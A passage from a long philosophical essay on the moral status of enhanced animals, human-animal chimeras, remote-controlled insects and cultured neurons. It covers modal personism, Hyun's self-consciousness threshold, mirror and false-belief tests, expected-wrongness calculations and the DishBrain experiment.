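Pașca's team ended its experiment with xenocortical mice, whose cortex is mostly human tissue, before any signs of consciousness were expected. This precaution makes sense if moral status depends on the mind an animal already has, but not if potential counts, because stopping early would deprive the animal of the future that gave it a claim. Nobody has shown that these mice could become persons, or anything like them. But if a laboratory did make an animal with that potential, ending the experiment early would not avoid wronging it unless Tooley is right that potential does not count.

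### What an individual could have been

An appeal to potential does not cover humans who can never become persons. In *What's Wrong with Speciesism* (2015), Kagan argues that most people accused of favoring their own species really hold a view that would include these humans, which he calls modal personism ("modal" refers to what is possible or necessary). On this view, persons count for more, and so, to a lesser extent, do individuals who are not persons but could have been. A man whose brain was damaged at birth could have been a person, but a cat could not.

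Kagan uses Superman to argue that moral status doesn't depend on species. According to *The Moral Significance of Animal Suffering*, a Practical Ethics report on one of his lectures, he remarked that no one thinks Superman matters less because he is of another species. A personist can therefore give an enhanced chimpanzee the moral status it deserves, and can still rank an impaired human above an ordinary chimpanzee with the same abilities. This seems to be what most people want.

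DeGrazia (2016), in *Modal Personhood and Moral Status*, doubts that someone who could have been a person, but is not, has a higher moral status because of that missed possibility. A football kicker who misses by hitting the upright came close to scoring, and his fans may reasonably regret it more than a wild miss, but his team still gets no points. Similarly, we may regret that someone is not a person without thinking that our regret changes his moral status.

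DeGrazia also compares two infants born without the parts of the brain needed for consciousness, one because of an accident of development in the womb and the other because of its genes. Kagan is willing to suppose that a being could not have existed with different genes. If so, only the first infant could have been a person, so on his view it has the higher status. This is hard to believe, because the two infants do not differ in what they can feel or do.

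McMahan imagines giving a dog genes that make new brain tissue grow, so that its abilities improve noticeably each month until, after several years, it is a person. Someone might object that the dog would cease to exist and a new individual would take its place. DeGrazia replies that, by the same reasoning, no adult was ever a newborn, since newborns are not persons either. The enhanced dog has the same continuing life and stream of experience as the dog it used to be.

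If a technique existed that could turn a dog into a person, every normal dog would be an animal that could have been a person. All dogs would therefore gain status, including those that never go near a laboratory. So would the unaltered control animals in an experiment that turned monkeys into persons. Dogs would also outrank any human whose genes ruled out personhood from the start and whom no treatment could help, which is the kind of ranking the theory was meant to prevent.

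Kagan could reply in two ways. He already allows that the possibility of being a person comes in degrees, so he could say that an untreated dog was never close to being one. But dogs would come closer as the technique got cheaper, and the price of gene therapy is a poor guide to how much a dog's pain matters. Alternatively, he could count only individuals who have lost the chance to become persons. McMahan objects that this is arbitrary, since a chance someone still has seems at least as important as one they have lost. Taken literally, this restriction would also favor an infant born without most of its brain over a healthy newborn.

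Other critics ask why possibility should matter at all. In *Pessimism About Motivating Modal Personism*, Adam Roberts doubts that anyone can support the view with more than bare intuition. In *Why Speciesism is Wrong* (2016), Singer adds that natural law ethicists have long held a similar view, on which individuals count for more if the typical adults of their species are persons, and that this view has long had critics. In *Kagan on Speciesism and Modal Personism*, Doran Smolkin sets out what he considers the best version, answers several objections to it, and raises others that he finds harder to answer. Kagan says only that the view deserves further consideration.

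### The strain in Arnason's "capacity"

Arnason's account depends on species when it is applied to humans, although it looked purely capacity-based when applied to monkeys. In his view, every human has the capacity for self-consciousness, including those whose brains will never support it, because he defines a capacity as an innate disposition typical of the species. This definition gives all humans full moral status, but it also makes his main claim about enhanced monkeys hard to state.

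He says that a genetically modified monkey would be a person if, and only if, it had the capacity for self-consciousness. Because self-consciousness is not typical of rhesus monkeys, a monkey that could think about its own past and worry about its future would, on his definition, have the ability but not the capacity, and so would not be a person. An unconscious human with no prospect of waking would still be a person, having the capacity without the ability.

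Arnason plainly doesn't intend this, since he says that such a monkey would have full moral status. The simplest repair is to say that a being has the capacity if its species typically has it or if the individual has developed it. Like the reply about Superchimp, this gives the right answers by using two different standards. It also makes enhanced animals' moral status less secure than humans'. A human who loses self-consciousness through brain damage remains a person, but an enhanced monkey that suffered the same damage would have only the status of an ordinary monkey, because monkeys don't typically have the capacity.

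The other solution is to judge humans, too, only by their individual abilities. Arnason says young children, people in comas and people with radical impairments might then lose full moral status. He thinks there would still be excellent reasons to treat at least some of them as if they had it, based on their ability to suffer and their moral value to others. But he gives the same sort of reason for protecting a pet dog, and most people want a firmer basis for protecting a child.

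He admits that he may be putting too much weight on the word "capacity". But any account that judges animals by their individual minds and humans by their species will hold enhanced animals to whichever standard is less generous at each point.

### Which species is a chimera?

If moral status depends on a being's kind, we need a way to determine what kind it is. Biologists define species by interbreeding, genetic separation or shared ancestry, among other criteria, depending on the question they are studying. Mules and ligers already fit these definitions badly, as do sheep-goat chimeras, which scientists have made by fusing embryos and which have wool on some parts of the body and hair on others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human/Non-Human Chimeras* (2009) also describes chicks that made quail calls after researchers transplanted part of a quail embryo's developing nervous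 system into them.

By ancestry, the mouse with human brain tissue is clearly a mouse. Its parents were mice, and any offspring would be mice, because the graft is confined to the brain. The composition of its cortex, at least by volume, gives a different answer. Monash Lens' *Pigs with human brain cells and biological chips* asks whether we should count human cells or consider where they are, and which matters more, "brain or buttocks". The obvious answer is the brain, because brains produce minds, but that reason appeals to capacities rather than species.

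Animals grown from embryos with mixed cells would be harder to classify. In 2021 scientists reported injecting human stem cells into macaque embryos, after which a significant proportion of the embryos' cells were human, though no such animal has been born. Ancestry would not settle what kind of animal it was. A defender of rational kinds could say that any being with some human ancestry belongs to a rational kind, but that would include a pig with a few human liver cells. They could instead require a minimum share of human cells, but the threshold would be arbitrary.

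### Moral confusion

In a 2003 paper, Robert and Baylis turned this difficulty into an argument against making chimeras. They thought that people grant humans full moral status whatever anyone thinks of them, but treat an animal largely according to what they want it for. Nobody would know which approach to apply to a being that was partly human. Worse, such a being might make people doubt that there is a sharp moral line between humans and animals, on which many laws and institutions depend. Robert and Baylis called the result "inexorable moral confusion", though they neither endorsed nor rejected it as a reason for a ban.

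The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers two replies. First, confusion is unlikely, because every chimera that existed when the article appeared was easy to classify as an animal, and most people would recognize a chimera that was plainly a person, whatever its species. Second, confusion might do some good by prompting people to reconsider the belief that human tastes outweigh animal lives, given that Americans slaughter some 9.5 billion farm animals a year. Julian Koplin and Dominic Wilkinson make a similar point in *Moral uncertainty and the farming of human-pig chimeras* (2019), arguing that doubts about how much pigs bred to grow human organs matter also apply to ordinary pigs.

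In *Will Human-Animal Chimeras Cause Moral Confusion?*, Devolder, Rottman and colleagues (2025) used three online surveys to test whether the public would be confused. The answers below are averages on scales from 1 to 7. On the comparative questions, 4 means "the same as an ordinary animal".

| Survey | Participants | Question | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 499 US adults | Does putting animal organs in people blur the human–animal distinction? | 2.94 (disagree) |
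| 2 | 182 UK adults | How much does a pig matter if it has a human heart? | 4.25 |
| 2 | Same | ...a human liver? | 4.21 |
| 2 | Same | ...human brain cells? | 4.66 |
| 3 | 330 US adults | How much is an animal with human brain tissue worth morally? | 4.20 |
| 3 | Same | How many moral rights should it have? | 4.01 |
| 3 | Same | How wrong is it to harm it? | 4.01 |
| 3 | Same | Does the tissue blur the line between humans and animals? | 2.01 (disagree) |

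In the second survey, people gave pigs with human parts slightly more moral value than ordinary pigs, although 72.7% chose "exactly the same". They gave a human with pig brain cells no less moral value than an ordinary human. In the third, people thought it just as acceptable to experiment on or kill rats with human brain tissue as ordinary rats. About three-quarters said that a rat, pig or chimpanzee with such tissue was 0% human. They were less willing to eat bacon from a pig with human brain tissue (4.27, against 5.46 for ordinary bacon), but the researchers suspect that this partly reflects a dislike of unnatural food.

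This is fairly strong evidence that these chimeras do not confuse people. The samples came from online panels in two countries, and the second sample was small and mostly female after the researchers dropped 67 people for failing attention checks. But the third survey, which was larger and preregistered, found much the same thing.

The surveys are less informative about enhancement. Participants in the third were told that the human tissue was not expected to change the rats' mental abilities, so it tested whether human tissue matters in itself, and the tissue made almost no difference. In the second survey, the pig with human brain cells got the largest increase in standing. Devolder and colleagues think this may be because people expected it to have a better mind, rather than because the cells were human.

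They also draw on earlier research in which people valued a human with low abilities above an animal with higher ones. From this they infer that even a much cleverer chimera would cause little confusion as long as people still saw it as an animal. That may be true, but it wouldn't help Superchimp if its neighbors were certain that it was only an animal and were wrong. The research also doesn't settle whether most people care about species or, as Kagan believes, about personhood, because the impaired human would rank higher under modal personism too. In *Ours Is a Speciesist World, Really*, Jaquet (2025) agrees with the many animal ethicists who think it is species.

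Devolder and colleagues did not test animals with far more human tissue, and described such chimeras as science fiction. Pașca's laboratory reported its xenocortical mice thirteen months later.

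## How much enhancement would make an animal a person, and could anyone tell?

A laboratory that made a monkey much more intelligent would need to know whether the monkey had become a person, or close enough to one that killing it for research would be wrong. Bioethicists have argued for years about where that threshold lies, mostly in discussing neural chimeras. Some set it so high that no laboratory animal will reach it soon, while others set it low enough that some ordinary laboratory monkeys may already be close.

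### Hyun's bar

Hyun (2016), in *What's Wrong with Human/Nonhuman Chimera Research?*, argues that human-like self-consciousness is the only new trait that might make an animal's use in research unacceptable. By this he means that the animal is aware of itself, and concerned for itself, as an agent that lasts through time, and has beliefs about its own experiences. A monkey that expects its food in the left-hand box would not qualify unless it could also think that it believes the food is there and might be wrong. Hyun holds that such thoughts probably need language.

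His argument that research animals will not get that far runs:

1. Only human-like self-consciousness would raise an animal's status enough to rule out research on it.
2. Even a wholly human brain develops this only after years of care, company and talk.
3. Laboratory animals get no such upbringing.
4. So human cells in an animal's brain will not give it that status.

Hyun makes much the same argument as lead author of the paper explaining the 2021 guidelines of the International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR), which do not require specialized review for transplants of human stem cells into animals after birth.

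In *Moral Permissibility of Transplantation of Human Brain Organoids into Animals*, Hyun (2022) says he thinks it arrogant to assume that human cells must improve an animal, and he expects illness and suffering instead. He cites a review of 150 studies in which scientists put human stem cells, or cells grown from them, into the nervous systems of mice, rats and monkeys. None of the animals in the review became more humanlike in thought or behavior. The xenocortical mice, which seemed more anxious than ordinary mice and no cleverer, fit his expectation fairly well.

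His claims about physical limits have held up less well. In 2022 he argued that a graft needs room in the skull, so surgeons have to remove some of the animal's brain, and they can't remove much without crippling or killing it. Pașca's laboratory got around this by breeding mice that never grew a proper cortex and letting human tissue fill the gap. The Transmitter's *Is it time to worry about brain chimeras* had called an animal brain made up largely of human neurons "unlikely to happen anytime soon". The mice now have a cortex made up largely of human neurons, though not a whole brain. These predictions of how much human tissue an animal can carry were too low, but Hyun's prediction about the resulting minds still stands.

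### Koplin's objection

Koplin (2022), in *Response to the ISSCR guidelines on human–animal chimera research*, argues against the reasons for thinking that no chimera could meet the threshold for personhood, but says little about where that threshold lies.

One of those reasons is the body. Hyun and his colleagues say that even a fully human brain would not develop a normal human mind inside a pig or a monkey, because it would have the wrong senses and limbs. Koplin answers that human bodies and brains vary enormously. Some people are born blind, deaf or without limbs. In 2007 doctors described a 44-year-old civil servant whose brain formed a thin layer around a large chamber of fluid, with more than half the usual volume missing, but whose neurological development was otherwise normal. These cases show that a human mind can develop despite large differences in body and brain, but all these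 people had human genes, so the cases don't show that one could develop in a pig. Hyun still needs to be confident that one couldn't, and nobody has the evidence for that either.

Koplin's argument about upbringing is better. The lack of an upbringing is reassuring only if moral status depends on what a being can do now rather than on what it could have done with better care. Human infants can't reflect on their own thoughts either, so on this view they would have no more protection than research animals. Some philosophers accept this, as Tooley does for newborns, but most people don't.

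Koplin then considers children who grow up without language because of extreme neglect, some of whom never learn to form sentences. If full moral status requires language, these children do not have it. Worse, a laboratory could then permissibly raise children without language to test toxic chemicals on them, and they would be better research subjects than chimeras because they are wholly human.

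Hyun could say that depriving a child of language wrongs her at the time, whatever status she has later. That is surely true, but it means that her lost prospects counted before she could speak, so the lost prospects of an animal that could have learned to reflect on its thoughts should count too. A laboratory therefore cannot avoid the problem by keeping such an animal in a bare cage or killing it young. In *Moral uncertainty and the farming of human-pig chimeras*, Koplin and Wilkinson imagine a future clinic that grows human fetuses for their kidneys and kills each baby a few minutes after birth. Nobody would defend the clinic on the grounds that the babies were not yet self-aware.

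The argument about neglected children defeats Hyun's use of upbringing as a safeguard, unless one agrees with Tooley about infants. But it does not show that Hyun's bar is too high. An animal that could not learn to reflect on its thoughts under any upbringing would still fall below that bar, and the argument gives no reason to treat that animal differently.

### What Hyun could answer

In one of several replies Erler works out on Hyun's behalf, Hyun could require only the potential for language. That would include healthy infants and, if Hyun is right that attempts to teach apes sign language have failed, exclude apes, though other experts dispute that they failed. Erler points out two problems. Embryos and fetuses would also qualify, which many people who support abortion would reject. And some neglected children lose the ability to learn language at around puberty, so they would stop qualifying.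 Hyun would also have to give up the upbringing argument, because a caged chimera with the potential for language would already have full moral status.

He could instead accept that some humans fall below the threshold and protect them for other reasons. One is that they belong to a rational kind, an argument Erler compares to that of a man who asks to practice law because most of his relatives have passed the bar exam. Another is that experiments on these humans would cause outrage and destroy trust in science. Or he could say that science in a democracy should respect what the public believes very strongly. This last reason would protect animals less, since the public is divided about them. In a 2021 Gallup poll, 52% of Americans found medical testing on animals ethically acceptable.

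Erler grants that appeals to outrage and democracy have some force. They would work as reasons for a law, but they are a bizarre explanation of why it is wrong to poison a neglected child, because they make the wrong depend on how other people would feel about it.

Hyun's best reply is that everyone who accepts animal research has this difficulty. If sentience were enough for full moral status, every human who can feel would have it, but so would laboratory mice, and most animal research would have to stop. Enhancement would then make no difference to status, since the animals would already have it in full. Anyone who rejects sentience as the standard must choose a more demanding one, which some humans will not meet. That is correct, but it doesn't justify Hyun's particular standard, since a less demanding one would exclude fewer people.

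### The level of a great ape

Erler proposes a lower threshold, based on DeGrazia's idea of a borderline person, a being with many but not all of the abilities that make up personhood. DeGrazia's main animal example is great apes, which plan, use tools, understand social rank and can recognize themselves in mirrors, but have no language. DeGrazia argues that humans at this level have full moral status, so apes should too. Erler adds that a transplant might raise some other animal, most likely a monkey, to the same level, and that its moral status should rise with it. He calls this "chimpanzification".

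DeGrazia's argument about enhanced apes depends on why the humans he compares them with have full moral status. If the reason is their abilities, the same abilities should count in an ape. If it is that they are human, or will grow into persons, nothing follows about apes. The argument is therefore strong for people who already reject species and potential as grounds for moral status, but it will not persuade many others.

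Erler also argues that Hyun and his ISSCR colleagues are inconsistent. Many countries ban or severely limit harmful experiments on great apes, and Hyun and his colleagues endorse those limits for chimera research, yet they hold that an altered monkey would have to go far beyond an ape before its status changed. According to Erler, Hyun has said that he is "very sympathetic" to protecting nonhuman primates from invasive research. He has also said that he wrote his account of self-consciousness for readers who think such research can be acceptable, which explains his position but doesn't make it consistent.

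Hyun can avoid Erler's bar because his reasons for leaving apes out of this research don't depend on their minds. His 2022 chapter gives two: international restrictions already exclude apes, and scientists can use other primates. Neither reason would protect a monkey with an ape's mind. Erler replies that if scientists are only respecting public feeling about apes, they should at least tell the public when an altered animal might reach the apes' level. This demand is modest and fair. Few people would defend the ape rules on such bureaucratic grounds, and anyone who thinks apes deserve protection because of what they can think and feel has accepted something close to Erler's bar.

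How much enhancement an animal would need to become a person depends on its species. Old World monkeys, such as macaques, are much closer in brain and skull size to chimpanzees than to adult humans, so they would need less enhancement than Hyun's standard suggests. Erler thinks rodents are unlikely to become persons in the foreseeable future. He cites Paul Harary and colleagues, who think transplants might improve a rodent's senses, movement, memory and sociability but consider self-awareness "much less likely".

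Erler does not settle which abilities a borderline person needs, or whether one of them would be enough, and hopes that experts will work this out. Until someone does, nobody can apply the standard. He also accepts that, depending on the answer, some species that laboratories already use might qualify without any enhancement.

### Mirrors and false beliefs

The obvious test for self-awareness is the mirror test, which the psychologist Gordon Gallup devised. Researchers mark an animal's face where the animal can't see the mark directly, then give it a mirror. An animal that uses the mirror to find and touch the mark has apparently understood that the reflection is its own.

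In 1999 Karyl Swartz and colleagues pooled several studies and found that 73 of 163 chimpanzees had recognized themselves in a mirror. Hyun takes this as a reason to doubt that chimpanzees are self-aware. Erler disagrees, arguing that if touching the mark is good evidence of self-awareness, the 73 are self-aware even though the other 90 failed. Many of those 90 may have been too young, since the ability appears in a chimpanzee's third year and is not robust until the age of five or six.

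Erler is right, and a failure is only weak evidence that an animal is not self-aware. Suppose that all 163 chimpanzees were self-aware, so the test misses 55% of self-aware animals, and that only self-aware animals pass. A researcher thinks there is a 10% chance that an enhanced monkey is self-aware, and the monkey fails. Out of 1,000 such monkeys, 100 would be self-aware, and 55 of those would fail, along with the other 900. The failure therefore lowers the chance that this monkey is self-aware from 10% to 55 in 955, or about 6%.

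Passing the mirror test is also harder to interpret than it used to be. Rhesus monkeys normally fail, but in 2017 Liangtang Chang and colleagues reported that they passed after learning to use a mirror, without being trained to touch marks on their faces. In 2019 Masanori Kohda, Alex Jordan and colleagues reported that cleaner wrasses, which are small reef fish, scraped their throats after seeing a mark there in a mirror. In 2023 Jun Yokose, Takashi Kitamura and colleagues found that black mice with a large patch of white ink on their foreheads groomed it more in front of a mirror, but only if they were used to mirrors and had grown up with mice that looked like them.

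If passing the mirror test were enough for full moral status, mice and some fish might have it. Hardly anyone who uses the test to argue for protecting apes would accept that, so a pass can at most be part of a wider case. A comparison would be more informative. If monkeys with a human gene needed far less mirror training than their unaltered relatives, that would be evidence of a real change. Farahany and Seth report that the US National Academies likewise said in 2021 that the most informative tests may be those that show a difference between altered and unaltered animals of one species.

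Researchers also test whether an animal understands that somebody else can be mistaken. In 2019 Fumihiro Kano, Christopher Krupenye and colleagues gave some great apes experience with an opaque barrier and others experience with one that was see-through at close range. The two barriers looked alike from a distance. All the apes then watched a film in which a person stood behind such a barrier while somebody moved an object. Apes that knew the barrier as opaque tended to look toward the place where the person would wrongly search. All the apes saw the same behavior on the screen, so they must have drawn on their own experience of what can be seen from behind the barrier.

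Hyun could say that without language this is not a belief about a belief. Some philosophers and psychologists think that chimpanzees and human infants may have a simpler ability, tracking "belief-like" states without representing them as beliefs. Ordinary monkeys may have something similar. In 2020 Taketsugu Hayashi and colleagues reported that Japanese macaques also looked ahead to where a mistaken person would search, and that they stopped doing so when the researchers silenced part of the prefrontal cortex. If passing false-belief tests made an animal a person, macaques, which are standard laboratory animals, would already be uncomfortably close to qualifying.

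Farahany and Seth suggest two further tests for animals with human brain tissue. One measures the brain's response when a longer pattern is broken. For example, a listener hears many groups of four identical tones followed by a different fifth, and then a group of five identical tones. The other looks for open-ended learning, in which an animal keeps linking new combinations of signals. Farahany and Seth reason that the more closely an altered mouse resembles an ordinary one, the stronger the evidence that it has at least a mouse's kind of consciousness. Both are tests of whether an animal is conscious at all, so passing them would not show that it was a person.

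### An animal that cannot say so

A person in an animal's body might have no way to tell anyone that it was a person. An enhanced monkey would still have a monkey's vocal tract and hands, and its keepers would have no reason to teach it signs. It might do badly on tests because it was bored, frightened or ill. Brain studies on monkeys commonly end with researchers killing the animal to examine its tissue, so the enhanced monkey might also die before anyone tested it.

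An animal's silence is only part of the problem. Chimpanzees communicate a great deal, and laboratories went on infecting and operating on them for decades while primatologists described their plans, alliances and preferences. So it matters who interprets an altered animal's behavior as well as what the animal does, and the interpreter should ideally not be someone with an experiment to finish.

Rules for a whole species could protect individuals that fail a test. Erler asks about "marginal chimpanzees", those that consistently fail when most others pass, and suggests that keeping regulation simple might justify treating every chimpanzee alike. But an enhanced monkey might be the only one of its kind, so if it failed the tests, there would be no group of successful relatives whose results could justify protecting it too.

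### Acting without knowing

Savulescu and Sawai (2023), in *Animus*, argue that functional studies must address the moral status of rats with human brain organoids. In an earlier essay, Savulescu held that until research settles the matter, people should treat a human-pig chimera as having the highest moral status it could plausibly have. This rule is generous, but it needs a limit, because philosophers can argue that almost any status is plausible.

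Koplin and Wilkinson discuss pigs that scientists hope to use for growing human organs. The technique disables the genes a pig embryo needs to grow an organ, such as a kidney, and adds human stem cells, which should grow a human one instead. Some human cells might also end up in the brain. They call the moral status of such a pig doubly uncertain, because we don't know what abilities it would have and we don't agree on which abilities matter.

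A calculation with invented numbers shows how the two uncertainties combine. Suppose that killing a being with full moral status has a wrongness of 1,000, and killing a pig without it has a wrongness of 1. Someone is 90% confident that full status requires reflecting on one's own thoughts, and 10% confident that simpler abilities, such as planning and a basic sense of self, are enough.

| | Pig with some human brain cells | Ordinary pig |
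|---|---|---|
| Chance that it reflects on its thoughts | 1% | 0% |
| Chance that it has the simpler abilities | 60% | 50% |
| Chance that it has full status | 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 60% = 6.9% | 0.1 × 50% = 5% |
| Expected wrong of killing it | 0.069 × 1,000 + 0.931 × 1 ≈ 70 | 0.05 × 1,000 + 0.95 × 1 ≈ 51 |

The 1% may be too high. Bourret, Martinez and colleagues (2016), in *Human–animal chimeras*, think a pig is very unlikely to develop a large human-like brain, partly because a sow's pregnancy lasts only about a third as long as a woman's. But most of the risk does not come from the human cells. Keeping them out of the brain, the usual safeguard, would only lower the expected wrong from 70 to 51, the figure for the pigs that people eat.

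The ordinary pig's numbers are not outlandish either. Pigs can move a cursor to a target with a joystick. In one experiment, a small pig learned where food was hidden, and a larger pig that did not know began to follow it and push it aside. The small pig then tended to wait until the larger one was far away, out of sight or busy before heading for the food. Koplin and Wilkinson claim only that nobody can be certain pigs lack a sophisticated mind, not that this proves they have one. People also have a motive for being certain that pigs don't. In another experiment, students who had just eaten beef jerky were less inclined to grant moral consideration to food animals than students who had eaten cashews.

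The reasons for killing matter too. Suppose that letting a patient die for lack of an organ has a wrongness of 100. Killing a chimera, with an expected wrongness of 70, would then be justified if it saved one patient. It is hard to believe that a supply of bacon justifies an expected wrongness of 51. So the reasoning that makes people nervous about growing organs in pigs counts at least as strongly against farming pigs for food, as Koplin and Wilkinson conclude.

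The result depends heavily on the invented numbers. If our imaginary person gives the less demanding view a 1% chance instead of 10%, the chimera's expected wrong falls to about 17 and the ordinary pig's to about 6. The human cells then account for most of the risk, and worrying more about chimeras makes sense. But killing an ordinary pig is still about six times as bad as our imaginary person first assumed.

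A deeper objection is that many people think no benefit could justify killing a being with full status, so they will not want to weigh the probability of doing so against the organs gained. Koplin and Wilkinson test this with another imaginary clinic, which usually grows organs in pigs but in a small percentage of cases has to use a human baby. Most people would tolerate only a very low percentage, certainly not 6.9%. The comparison is not exact, because some babies certainly die in the clinic, whereas the chimeras might all have the status of ordinary pigs. It is also debatable whether a calculation should treat doubt about ethics like doubt about a pig's brain. Someone who is confident that only reflective beings have full status might refuse to let a view they reject determine most of the answer. But they would need to be very confident, and the disagreement among philosophers gives them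 little reason to be.

Koplin and Wilkinson use rules of thumb. One forbids any action that raises a reasonable fear of seriously harming beings with full moral status. This could forbid too much, since refusing to grow organs also leads to deaths. Hyun wrote in 2016 that about 22 Americans died each day waiting for an organ. Their weaker rule allows such a risk only when nothing safer would bring the same benefit. This rule is more useful for animals made to work, because applying it means considering what the work is and who or what else could do it. A search for survivors that no machine or trained dog could manage might pass. Neiry's use of pigeons for aerial photography would fail if there were a reasonable fear that a pigeon had full moral status, because an ordinary drone can take the same photographs.

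## When a being is assembled from living and machine parts, what has the moral status?

Testing an enhanced monkey assumes that the ability being tested belongs to the monkey, and that there is a single subject. Either assumption may be false when part of the system is a machine. A rat that follows a computer's directions may not have become better at navigating, and neurons on a chip may not form a subject at all.

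Being built should not in itself affect a being's moral status. Douglas, Powell and Savulescu (2013), in *Is the creation of artificial life morally significant?*, argue that an organism's origins make no difference to its moral status. Attaching a circuit board to a cockroach does not make it feel less, and neurons that could suffer would matter even if a company had grown them to order. Moral status depends on which part of the assembly, if any, feels and thinks.

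### Does the computer's skill belong to the rat?

In "The Extended Mind" (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a mind can include things outside the body. Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down everything he needs to know in a notebook. To get to the Museum of Modern Art in New York, Otto looks up the address, while a woman called Inga simply remembers it. The argument runs:

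1. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she called the address to mind, because her memory held it ready for use.
2. Otto's notebook does the same job for him.
3. If something outside the head does a job that we would readily call mental if it happened inside the head, it is mental too.
4. So the address is one of Otto's beliefs, and the notebook is part of his mind.

Clark and Chalmers added conditions so that their view would not make every library part of everyone's mind. Otto's notebook meets them because he always has it with him, can easily get information from it, and trusts it automatically. They were less sure about also requiring that he consciously accepted the information at some point in the past.

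The maze rats at Zhejiang University meet these conditions poorly. The computer helped them only during the assisted runs, and they could not consult it. They followed its signals because doing so had brought pulses of reward, and they may not have known that a touch on the whiskers was related to the route to the water. A closer human comparison is a driver who turns left whenever a buzzer sounds because someone gives him a chocolate each time.

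If anything, the operator's mind extends into the animal. Neiry's operator chooses where the pigeon goes and looks through its camera, much as Otto opens his notebook when he needs it. But even if the pigeon were part of the operator's mind in this way, the pigeon, not the operator, would feel its pain.

Many philosophers reject the extended mind. Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa argue that Clark and Chalmers confuse being connected to a thinking process with being part of one. They joke that, on this view, a pencil coupled to a mathematician thinks that two and two make four. Robert Rupert points out that a notebook doesn't behave like human memory. For example, people remember a pair of words better if they made up the link between them, and a notebook shows no such effect. He thinks it simpler to say that minds use tools. Clark replies that a notebook only has to play roughly the same role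 as memory, since a Martian whose memory worked differently from ours would still have a memory.

The maze rats fail Clark and Chalmers's conditions, so deciding their case does not require settling this dispute. The dispute would matter for a rat that wore such a device all its life and learned to call on it at will. If the device counted as part of that rat's mind, breaking it would injure the rat, whereas otherwise it would only damage laboratory equipment. But the rat's moral status would hardly change. Better navigation does not make pain worse, as Singer would point out, or bring the self-awareness that Arnason requires. On McMahan's account, the device would raise the rat's status only if it stored something that connected the rat's life over time, such as its past experiences or its plans, which a map of a maze does not do.

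Neiry's rat Pythia, which passes on answers from an AI system, shows the problem with counting a device's abilities toward moral status without any such limit. If the AI's knowledge counted as the rat's, anyone could raise a rat's moral status by connecting it to a better AI. Almost nobody would accept that, probably because the AI's reasoning makes no difference to what the rat feels, wants or understands. Chalmers himself has argued that consciousness does not extend into such devices, even if beliefs do.

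If the device does not count as part of the rat, it is a guide, and the rat's moral status is unchanged. People could still owe the rat something because of the device, since an animal that has come to rely on a guide may suffer from losing it, as a blind person might from losing a guide dog. So whether the device counts as part of the rat makes less difference in practice than it seems to.

Hampson's monkeys are an easier case, because the stimulator supported their own decision-making and gave them no signal to interpret. Of the devices in these experiments, it is the most likely to count as part of an animal's mind.

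### What might a cockroach or a jellyfish feel?

If cockroaches feel nothing, steering one through rubble wrongs it no more than steering a toy car wrongs the car. But the evidence that insects feel something has grown. In 2011 Melissa Bateson and colleagues trained honeybees to expect sugar with one smell and bitter quinine with another. They shook some of the bees for a minute, as a badger raiding the hive might, and gave all of them mixtures of the two smells. The shaken bees were more likely to refuse the ambiguous mixtures, much as anxious people are more likely to expect bad outcomes.

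In 2022 Matilda Gibbons and colleagues let bumblebees choose between heated and unheated feeders. The bees avoided the heated feeders when both kinds held equally sweet sugar water, but used them more often when the unheated feeders held weaker sugar water. A reflex would not vary with the sugar. Gibbons and colleagues also reviewed the evidence on insect pain against eight criteria, such as having pain receptors and brain regions that combine information from several senses. Adult flies and cockroaches met six of the eight, which they called strong evidence of pain.

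Some evidence suggests that insects may not feel pain. They often keep walking normally on a crushed leg, and a locust may keep feeding while a mantis eats it. Engineers could also program a robot to weigh heat against sugar, and few people would think the robot was in pain.

Salon's *We can turn bugs into flying, crawling RoboCops* quotes the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, which many scientists and philosophers signed in 2024. The signatories see "at least a realistic possibility" of conscious experience in insects, and think it irresponsible to ignore that possibility when making decisions that affect them. Kristin Andrews, a philosopher who helped write the declaration, told Salon it is "pretty safe" to assume that insects feel something, but the declaration's more cautious wording fits the evidence better.

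*Ethics of biohybrid robotics and invertebrate research* (Xu, Lenczewska and colleagues, 2025) discusses moon jellyfish that carry a small electronic controller, which makes their muscles contract at a chosen rate so that they swim faster. The long-term aim is to use them to monitor the ocean. A moon jellyfish has two nets of nerves and eight sensory structures around the edge of its bell, but it has no brain, and nobody has found pain receptors in it. If someone cuts one in half, both halves can live on, which makes it hard to identify a single subject in the whole animal.

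Two of the five authors, Nicole Xu and John Dabiri, built these devices, so they have an interest in concluding that jellyfish feel nothing. But the paper's case rests on anatomy that other biologists have described. Its main weakness is that few researchers have looked for pain in jellyfish. In 2023 scientists reported that box jellyfish, which belong to a different class, learned to avoid obstacles after bumping into them, which many people would not have expected of an animal without a brain.

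The philosopher Jonathan Birch proposed in 2017 that where animals may face serious harm, a lack of full scientific certainty about their sentience, or capacity to feel, is no reason to put off cost-effective protection. As a standard of evidence, he proposed that lawmakers should aim to protect a whole order (a group such as flies, or cockroaches and termites) if well-conducted experiments find at least one credible sign of sentience in at least one of its species.

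Under Birch's rule, researchers don't have to test every species. Evidence from household cockroaches would cover the giant burrowing cockroaches that Le's team fitted with injectors, because both belong to the same order. The rule would not protect moon jellyfish on present evidence. Xu and colleagues nonetheless cite Birch in support of treating invertebrates as though they could feel pain, which is more cautious than his rule requires.

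Much depends on which signs count as credible. Requiring only one positive result sets a low bar, so a careless list of signs could admit almost anything. If the list included simple learning, for example, some systems with no body would pass.

### Neurons on a chip

*In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022) describes DishBrain, a system that connected neurons on a chip covered with tiny electrodes to a version of the video game Pong. The neurons were grown from mouse embryos and human stem cells. Eight electrodes delivered pulses whose location and rate depended on the ball's position. Activity in two other regions of the chip controlled the paddle, with one region moving it up and the other moving it down.

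Kagan's team used the free energy principle, a theory from the neuroscientist Karl Friston. It holds that brains and other living systems act to reduce surprise, which here means a statistical measure of how unexpected an input is, not a feeling. When the paddle hit the ball, the cells got a short, regular burst of pulses. When it missed, they got four seconds of unpredictable pulses, and the game restarted with the ball going in a random direction. If the theory was right, the cells would change their activity to avoid the unpredictable pulses, and the paddle would hit the ball more often.

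That happened within about five minutes. Rallies became longer in both mouse and human cultures, and in none of the comparison conditions:

- chips with fluid but no neurons
- cultures that moved the paddle but got no information about the ball
- a computer simulation that moved the paddle at random

In a further experiment, the team replaced the unpredictable pulses with silence for some cultures and removed the consequences of a miss for others. Only the cultures that received the full feedback improved within a session. They did not get steadily better over three days of play, so the results are not evidence of a lasting skill.

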